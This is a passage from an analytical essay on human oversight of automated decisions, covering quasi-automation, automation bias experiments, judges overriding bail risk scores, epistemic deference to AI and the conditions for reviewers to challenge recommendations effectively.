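The software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media posts bought from private companies. For each passenger, it estimates the probability that she belongs to a group of criminals, such as drug smugglers. When it flags a woman on an incoming flight, the officer at the border is formally free to let her through. But Frontex, the EU's border agency, has said that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that the officer gets much longer for a flagged one. The police force also has a reason to want the search, because the result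 helps it test the software's predictions whether or not the officer finds anything. If he searches her and finds nothing, the search is still officially his choice, and he is personally liable for any mistake. Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

The evidence for parts of this is thin. The 12-second figure is for border checks in general, and the claim that officers almost never ignore a flag relies on conversations with people who know these systems. But if Wagner is right about the testing, the force had effectively decided on the search before the woman reached the desk, and its records should show this.

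Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. They include how much time, training, support and information the person has, whether she must adapt to the system more than it adapts to her, and how much liability she carries. Wagner treats heavy liability as a warning sign rather than evidence that her role is serious, because an organisation may have put her there to take the blame.

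His remaining criterion is that the reviewer has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so. The authority matters, but regular disagreement is a poor requirement. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an excellent reviewer will hardly ever disagree. The EDPS example has the same problem. It applies Wagner's term to a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which they would also have done if it was usually right. Either way, the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and build their safeguards accordingly.

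### What a reviewer has to understand

Understanding "the system" can mean understanding at least four different things, and a reviewer doesn't need all of them for every decision:

| Object | In the claim with the late wages | When the reviewer needs to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inner workings | The code that turns a file into a recommendation | Rarely, though somebody who builds, buys or audits it must |
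| The grounds for this recommendation | The software counted the 400 as March income | When she owes the claimant reasons, or when the software may have applied a rule or fact that doesn't fit |
| The track record and limits | The software is wrong on 5% of claims and handles late wages badly | Whenever she gives its output any weight |
| The case | The payslip on page 11 | Whenever there is evidence that she is able to judge |

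For benefit claims, job applications and summaries of files, knowing the case matters most. The caseworker could find the payslip on page 11 and grant the claim without knowing anything about the software, but even a perfect understanding of the code wouldn't tell her the payslip was there.

The software's track record becomes more important as the case gets harder for the reviewer to judge directly. But an overall error rate is of limited use to her, since she can know that 5% of recommendations are wrong without knowing which ones. It is much more useful to know that the software mishandles late wages, because then she knows to look for payslips.

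She needs to know the grounds for a recommendation when someone must be able to contest the decision. If the letter says only that the man's income was too high, he may not realise that the software counted his January wages in March. Knowing the grounds also lets her see when a recommendation depends on something that doesn't apply, as with the patient who would refuse a blood transfusion. The grounds, like the explanations discussed earlier, have to be specific enough to check.

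People responsibly use many instruments they can't explain. A physician will treat a patient for high potassium on the strength of a blood test, though she may have no idea how the analyser measures potassium. This is a good reason not to require her to understand the model's inner workings, but it doesn't weaken the case for the other items in the table. She knows the normal range and roughly how precise the test is. She knows that blood cells can burst while a nurse is taking the sample and release potassium, which makes the reading too high, so she may repeat the test if the result is surprising. She also knows the patient, including whether he has a kidney disease that would explain the result.

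The analyser also differs from most decision software in that it reports one quantity and leaves the treatment to her, and laboratories regularly check it against samples with known values. Until its independent evaluation, the Epic Sepsis Model was more like an instrument that no outsider had checked. An update to decision software can also make its track record obsolete.

As a rough test, a reviewer understands a decision well enough to answer for it if she can defend it without citing the system's output as the reason. "The software recommended refusal" fails this test. "He earned 1,900 in March and the limit is 1,600" seems to pass, but both numbers were on her screen, so a questioner should ask how she knows what he earned. If her answer is that the figure came from the software, she is still citing its output. If she checked the file, she can describe the payslip, or at least explain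 what a payment of 400 was for. The follow-up question also helps expose a reason she made up afterwards.

The test is too strict for the physician, who can't defend the treatment without citing the potassium reading. She can cite it as evidence if she can also explain why she trusts the reading for this patient and what contrary evidence she looked for. The caseworker can't justify relying on the screen in the same way, because the payslips are in the file.

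### Does accountability make people check?

Having to answer for recommendations may not make a reviewer examine them as closely as employers might hope, because the software may make her feel less responsible. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and their actions, and that the problem is worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

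The classic experiments used simulated cockpits. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes one in which students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. On six others it failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed 2.4 of those events on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Knowing that the aid could be wrong was not enough to make them check it.

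Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance in simulated flights and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias, and participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. Both groups were accountable for getting things right, whereas Cigna's scorecards reportedly measured speed.

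A later experiment found a similar benefit. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less encouraging results when they ran a similar experiment with professional pilots. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made these pilots more careful, since careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.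 A plausible explanation for the overall result is that professionals already have their own sense of how much they must answer for, and an experimenter's announcement adds little.

In a study by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), *Check the box!*, participants chose job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. The researchers told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. The group told about errors checked the recommendations more intensively, but the group told about responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants.

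This may be consistent with the cockpit experiments. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to others. Telling someone that a decision is hers may have less effect than telling her that somebody will ask about it. The warning about errors also gave participants a reason to look, unlike a reminder of their duty.

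In a small experiment, Wilkins told 20 people that he would interview them after a computer game with an automated partner, and told another 20 that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, though he doesn't regard the results as conclusive. He also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability generally works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the audience. This is probably because people who know what the audience thinks can prepare by agreeing with it. If the caseworker knows that her manager admires the software, she can prepare for his questions by confirming everything it recommends. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience. An office could still have someone from outside the team pick a few decisions each week, including acceptances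 as well as overrides, and ask for the reasons.

This kind of accountability differs from blame after an accident. A caseworker who knows on Monday that somebody may question her on Friday can read the files more carefully in between. The operators at Three Mile Island could do nothing about the accident by the time the headlines appeared. Blame might still make other people careful, but they may also avoid whatever gets people blamed, which could include overriding recommendations. Wagner describes an alternative from EU civil aviation called a "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence.

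Holding people accountable also can't give them information they don't have. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment could check the aid against instruments that were always right, so more effort would have caught its errors. Cigna's directors reportedly had nothing comparable to check a claim against.

### Who answers for the system

Ben Green surveyed government policies on human oversight and argues, in a 2022 paper quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that such policies can do active harm. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds no empirical evidence that adding human oversight improves decisions. He argues that the requirement nevertheless makes an algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt one that it would otherwise have had trouble justifying. If the algorithm then harms people, the agency can blame the employee who approved each decision.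 Green calls this a "loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability". He would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the oversight they propose works.

Reviewers seem to have prevented some errors in the Michigan fraud cases, so the claim about evidence is too broad if it means that they never help. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because even a reviewer who catches half of the errors can shield an agency from blame for software it should have fixed. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) raises a similar doubt about EU technology law, where it remains unclear whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

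A defender of oversight rules can reply that a named decision-maker gives the affected person someone to question, which is a real benefit. The man with the late wages can phone the caseworker and ask her to look at page 11, and if she does, he may have his housing support within a week. Some of the people Michigan's system accused of fraud had no such person. A claimant may find it much easier to question a caseworker than to challenge the design of a computer system.

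But the reply works only if she can see the file and change the decision. If she can't, naming her just gives the man someone other than the agency to be angry with. Even if she can, naming her helps only him, because the software will go on counting late wages in the wrong month for everyone else, including people who never phone. She can answer for what she did with his file, but she didn't choose the software or decide how thoroughly to test it, so the agency should also name an official who has to answer for those decisions.

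## When following the system is the better choice

An official responsible for the software might ask why caseworkers should question it at all if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose it gets 95% of claims right and a caseworker deciding alone gets 85% right. If she always follows her own judgment, accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and 100 more people in every 1,000 get a wrong decision. Telling her to read the files carefully won't help if she already needs to do that to reach 85%.

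She can improve on the software only if she can tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Suppose she would get 40 of the software's 50 mistakes right, but would get 140 of its 950 correct recommendations wrong. Every claim ends in a grant or a refusal, so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. They disagree on 180 claims, and the software is right about 140 of those (78%). The result depends on which of the 180 she overrides:

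| Recommendations she overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Wrong decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 180 | 40 | 140 | 150 |
| Half of them, at random | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| 40, of which she is right about 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the 40 she is right about | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Overriding the software reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. Okoro was right in 35 of her 75 overrides (47%), so she did slightly worse than the software would have alone.

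This argument treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone does four times as much harm as wrongly paying someone, the caseworker should override a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 20%. When she disagrees with the software, she is right 22% of the time. If that holds for refusals, she would do slightly less harm by overriding every refusal she disagrees with than by accepting them, even though she would make more mistakes.

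### How often people make a good system worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

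The average loss was 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options, as a caseworker does. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19. That gain wasn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran using the same design and an equally accurate AI:

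| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the caseworker who is right 85% of the time is in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews, and an office would be unwise to expect her to improve on software that is right 95% of the time.

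Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI and found a similar pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The exact figure is provisional because AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

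These averages may underestimate what experienced reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn, for instance from feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave both feedback and AI explanations tended to show gains over the better performer, while studies with explanations but no feedback tended to show losses. The studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't establish that feedback caused the gains. A benefits office may also be unable to give reviewers much feedback, because it never learns that some of its refusals were wrong.

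Doctors often lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In a late 2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 74% for those with conventional resources only and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In a newer trial with a stronger model, the advice helped physicians, but they were still much less accurate than the model alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 physicians for up to three possible diagnoses in complex kidney cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time after they had seen GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%.

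In 178 instances, a physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The physician ended with the right answer in 85 of them but not in the other 93. When the physician was initially right and GPT-5 was wrong, only one of 69 answers became wrong. On these cases, physicians made far more errors by not adopting correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that written cases present selected information about a single diagnosis, so the result can't show that GPT-5 would do better than physicians on a ward.

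### Judges who override risk scores

Officials may have information that the software lacks, which should make their overrides more useful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

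It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' cases to estimate how all defendants with such scores would have behaved. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look inaccurate just for being lenient.

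Defendants released by the judges missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often, on average, than those the algorithm would have released at the same rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to override.

The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Information that the algorithm lacks can make a decision better or worse, depending on who uses it.

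Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would require knowing who they are. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably, even with several hundred cases per judge on average. This would be harder still for an office with fewer cases and less measurable outcomes.

The bail study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers only one city. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomized whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation on cash bail. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the tool alone did worse than the judge.

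Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies define a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, so a harsher tool makes more errors by this measure even if it ranks defendants sensibly. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. The study of the 62 judges removed this difference in harshness by matching release rates. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that comparisons of judges with algorithms have mixed results, with little evidence on when overrides help. An agency should therefore test its own software before assuming that it makes better decisions.

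People may also do better when they can check a recommendation against documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. People working with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. A reviewer can look for a missing document when deciding a case, whereas a bail judge can't check in advance whether a defendant will come back to court.

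### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Joseph Raz used a similar argument to explain why people should sometimes obey an authority. Suppose the caseworker gives the software's recommendation some extra weight, but still overrides it when she feels strongly enough. When she follows it, she is wrong as often as the software, but when she overrides it, Raz's argument implies that she is still wrong as often as she would have been without it. So she would do best to let the recommendation replace her judgement entirely.

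Linda Zagzebski extended this from obedience to belief. On her view, when someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces that person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The person still remembers those reasons but sets them aside, as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which the task is to guess whether a light will next flash green or red. It flashes green 75% of the time. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if they can't foresee the colour (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. A caseworker who overrides a few recommendations each day to show that she is using her judgement makes the same mistake as the people who sometimes guess red.

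Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant information. That assumption is false for the late-wages claim, where the payslip gives her a specific reason to think the software has gone wrong. The argument also fails if she can tell when her judgement is more reliable than usual, as the caseworker who was right in 30 of 40 overrides could.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that someone who replaces her own reasons with an authority's word can't reject even an outrageous claim. In her example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence to the contrary, it is rational for her to believe him. Lackey would treat experts as advisers instead. A defender of Zagzebski could reply that such a claim shows the pastor was never an authority, but the churchgoer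 can only notice this if she still gives her own reasons some weight.

In theory, weighing the system's recommendation against one's own evidence is better than simply following it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which a person who combines the evidence perfectly is always at least as accurate as she or the AI would be alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already includes all of hers. Real people combine evidence less well. If the caseworker finds 1,900 in the bank records and takes this as confirmation of the software's figure, which came from the same records, she has counted them twice. A person who weighs evidence badly may therefore do better to let the system's judgement replace her own.

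Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a compromise. By default, a person should defer to an AI system that has proved more reliable than she is. She should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
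- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception covers the payslip, but it could also excuse most of the bail judges' bad overrides, since they too had information the algorithm lacked. A stricter version would allow an override only when the new information, if correct, would settle the matter. The payslip meets that test because the rules determine which month the wages belong to, but a bad impression of a defendant wouldn't settle a bail decision even if it were accurate.

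### Warranted reliance and blind acceptance

A reviewer can reasonably accept a recommendation without working out the answer herself if she knows the system's record on similar cases, checks that this case is within the system's scope, and watches for signs that the system has failed. If she does none of these, she is accepting the recommendation blindly, even if it turns out to be right.

Suppose that the software's 50 mistakes are unevenly spread. It handles regular wages well but irregular wages badly, while the caseworker is right 85% of the time on both:

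| Who decides | Wrong, of 900 claims with regular wages | Wrong, of 100 claims with irregular wages | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| The caseworker | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Software for regular wages, caseworker for irregular | 18 | 15 | 33 |

If she follows the software on regular wages and decides the other 100 claims herself, the office makes fewer mistakes than if either decided every claim, and she examines only a tenth of the files. She still has to glance at the other 900 for a payslip with odd dates or an income that doesn't fit the job. If someone asks why she accepted one of them, she can say that the software is right on 98% of such claims and that she saw no sign of irregular wages. She has examined whether to rely on the software, which Marsh never did, but she hasn't fully engaged with the individual claim, because she would have accepted most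 of the 18 wrong recommendations too.

Sending her the difficult claims won't help much if she follows the software on those too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but didn't significantly raise it on those the AI got wrong. People who saw the model's output directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

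Justified reliance also depends on an up-to-date record of the software's accuracy. If caseworkers accept its recommendation on every claim with regular wages, the office will have no independent decisions to compare with the software's, so someone has to keep checking a sample of those claims in full.

### A person's claim to be heard

Some reasons for human judgement would remain even if the software were more accurate on every kind of claim. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that accuracy may not be a court's only goal, or even its most important one, and that people may see human decisions as morally superior and more legitimate. A claimant may also want to be heard, whether or not being heard changes the outcome.

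An agency may also care about how its decisions affect different groups. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible harm to pursue. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, and the staff narrowed it to 9%. That could be a reason to keep staff involved, though it doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

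Having a person decide for these reasons leads to more wrong decisions if the person is less accurate than the software. For example, the caseworker who is right 85% of the time would make 100 more wrong decisions in every 1,000 if they decided every claim. Some claimants would presumably prefer the software, especially if they could still speak to someone after a refusal.

A hurried approval doesn't meet the claim to be heard either. In the city with the 62 judges, the judges generally decided from the risk report before the bail hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video link from the jail for a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. A human had made the decision, but the defendant had no chance to speak to the judge first.

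The benefits office could do better without requiring a full review of every claim. Reading each of the 900 files with regular wages for ten minutes would take 150 hours. If the office relied on the software for those claims, its caseworkers could use much of that time to phone the people it was about to refuse.

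## What makes it possible to challenge a recommendation

A phone call may give the caseworker a good reason to reject a recommendation, but this helps the claimant only if the caseworker can act on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

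### What the caseworker would need

She has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the decision or its effects. The benefits office would have to give her a "change" button that works, permission to use it, and a process in which her decision reaches the claimant. If she lacked only causal power, she would read the payslip, realise that the man qualifies and click "change", and the refusal would go out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option. The EDPS describes a similar case from 2020, when the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group of experts, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

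How much power a reviewer needs depends on the task. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone reviewing the output of software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard it and report the problem to the supplier.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The caseworker would need the whole file, the rule on late wages, some idea of the software's usual errors, and a clear account of what happens when she clicks "change". Without this knowledge, she could be alert, well-meaning and free to override the software, and still confirm the refusal because her screen showed only an income above the limit. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often had too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence.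 It recommends training people on examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which encountering failures during training reduced automation bias.

Self-control means that the caseworker can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion can undermine it as well as weak willpower, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. American investigators blamed her distraction, but they also found that Uber's system did too little to detect or prevent it. The benefits office would have to give the caseworker breaks, some variety and a tolerable number of claims. If she lacked only self-control, she might have the payslip open in front of her at the end of a long afternoon and fail to take it in.

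She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks she was put there to reduce. If she lacked only these, she would find the mistake and know how to correct it, but still confirm the refusal because she dislikes the claimant or wants to meet her target. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary staff can also have conflicting duties. A recruiter, for example, may have to correct unfair rankings and also invite only the candidates who look strongest. An office can remove targets that conflict with good intentions and state which duty comes first, but it can't give staff the intentions themselves.

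According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also means well. Their account of responsibility matches the control and knowledge conditions that philosophers place on blame.

The conditions affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants in an oversight experiment without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than those with one. The finding is about how people felt, but a caseworker who believes her clicks make no difference may well stop trying to learn what she would need to know to challenge a recommendation. Time pressure can weaken two conditions at once, because it leaves her less time to read and, in extreme cases, too little time to press the button.

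Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, since a factory and a benefits office need different amounts. That is reasonable, but it leaves a difficulty with "if and only if". Okoro seems to have met all four conditions, and her decisions were still slightly worse than the software's. One could reply that she lacked sufficient knowledge because she couldn't tell her good overrides from her bad ones. The definition would then hold, but an office could tell whether its reviewers met it only by measuring their performance. The four conditions are more useful for finding out why a reviewer can't challenge a recommendation than for predicting whether her challenges will be right.

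### Control over the whole system

Some philosophers ask what it takes for people to control an automated system, instead of what a single reviewer needs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed their account for autonomous weapons and hoped to extend it to other machines. They agree that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person can press a button by reflex when a light comes on without having the information or options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions:

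- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

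The benefits software fails the tracking condition on late wages. If the payslip had dated the 400 to March instead of January, the man's March income would have been 1,900 and a refusal would have been right. The software recommends a refusal in both cases, so its output doesn't depend on the fact that ought to decide the claim.

A system can also track some of an office's reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, and distal reasons, which are more general and further from it. A manager may want the day's letters out by five o'clock and also want everyone who qualifies to get support. Software could send every letter on time and still fail to get support to everyone who qualifies. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had followed its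 instructions would miss that failure.

The reviewer doesn't have to meet the tracing condition herself. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that, on this account, a system is under meaningful human control as long as the conditions hold for some of the many people involved. An engineer who understands the benefits software could therefore satisfy the tracing condition even if Marsh confirms every claim. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements. They add something that Sterz and colleagues leave out, since even an ideal caseworker can't make bad software respond to the right facts, but they don't specify what the office should put on the caseworker's screen.

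Gaube and colleagues' framework from the Dagstuhl seminar is more practical. It divides successful monitoring into three parts, which are that the relevant information is available, that the overseer detects it, and that she interprets it correctly. For the late-wages claim, the payslip has to be in the file, the caseworker has to turn to page 11, and she has to see why the January date matters. All three fall under epistemic access, but they need different remedies. Scanning more documents won't help a caseworker who never opens them. Even if the payslip is highlighted, she needs to know the rule to interpret it.

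In the same framework, she can intervene successfully only if she is able to act and the action is feasible. Being able to act includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. Feasibility depends partly on how much time and effort the action takes and what it costs the organisation, so an override can be permitted but impractical.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among different people. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system, while compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The caseworker can grant the man's claim in real time, but she also needs a way to report the mistake to someone who will change how the software counts wages. The EDPS would also collect reports from claimants, through feedback forms and clear routes of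 appeal.

The seminar turned the framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Completing it for hiring exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. It is useful to learn this before anyone applies for a job, but completing a template can't show that the overseers will catch more errors.

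### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Experiments that change the review process come closer to showing what makes it possible to challenge a recommendation. The best-known change is cognitive forcing, which may require the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, or to spend some time on the case before deciding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests asking reviewers for their own decision first when the task isn't urgent.

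An early study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing people an explanation for each recommendation. But people tended to like and trust a system less when its design made them perform better. The benefit was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they are motivated to do demanding thinking. An office that introduced cognitive forcing might therefore annoy all its staff and mainly improve the work of those already inclined to think hard.

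Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether making their own judgment first would help people cope with a system that was breaking down. The 48 participants, all of whom the researchers call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, listening through headphones while viewing a display of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

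Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave a classification and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked.

The researchers edited the recommendations so that they got steadily worse. They were correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as another sign that something was badly wrong.

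Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. In the opening block the participants did worse than the AI's 90%, so they would have done better to accept everything. Afterwards they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Judging first didn't help:

| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the last ten sounds | 52% | 65% |
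| Reported the decline unprompted | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 8 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting the recommendation. Those who answered before seeing it rejected it about half the time. Yet their initial answers were not significantly less accurate than at the start of the experiment. They could still classify the sounds, but they changed right answers to wrong ones after the AI disagreed.

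Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Confidence in the initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI had fallen significantly only by the fourth. A participant who believed the system was 96% accurate and kept disagreeing with it had some reason to think she was the one making mistakes. The experiment didn't vary the 96% figure, so it can't show whether people would have stood by their answers if the claimed accuracy had been lower.

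The gap between 52% and 65% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although their patterns across the four blocks did. Scores in the last block varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% interval for the difference, from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore neither supports cognitive forcing nor establishes that it does harm.

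The study also has limits as a guide to hospitals. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience didn't affect the results. Participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The four blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The mismatched displays also make it impossible to say exactly what produced the results in the last block. A real system would probably fail less dramatically, which could make the failure harder to notice.

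The dermatologists who kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong had also judged first. They were more experienced, they were working in their own field, and the researchers had told them that the AI was only 80% accurate. Any of these differences could explain why they kept their answers. A reviewer who has recorded a judgement still needs a reason to believe it when the recommendation conflicts with it. A heart murmur is hard to point to once the recording has ended. The caseworker can point to the dates on a payslip, so judging first might work better for her, although the heart-sound experiment doesn't show whether it would.

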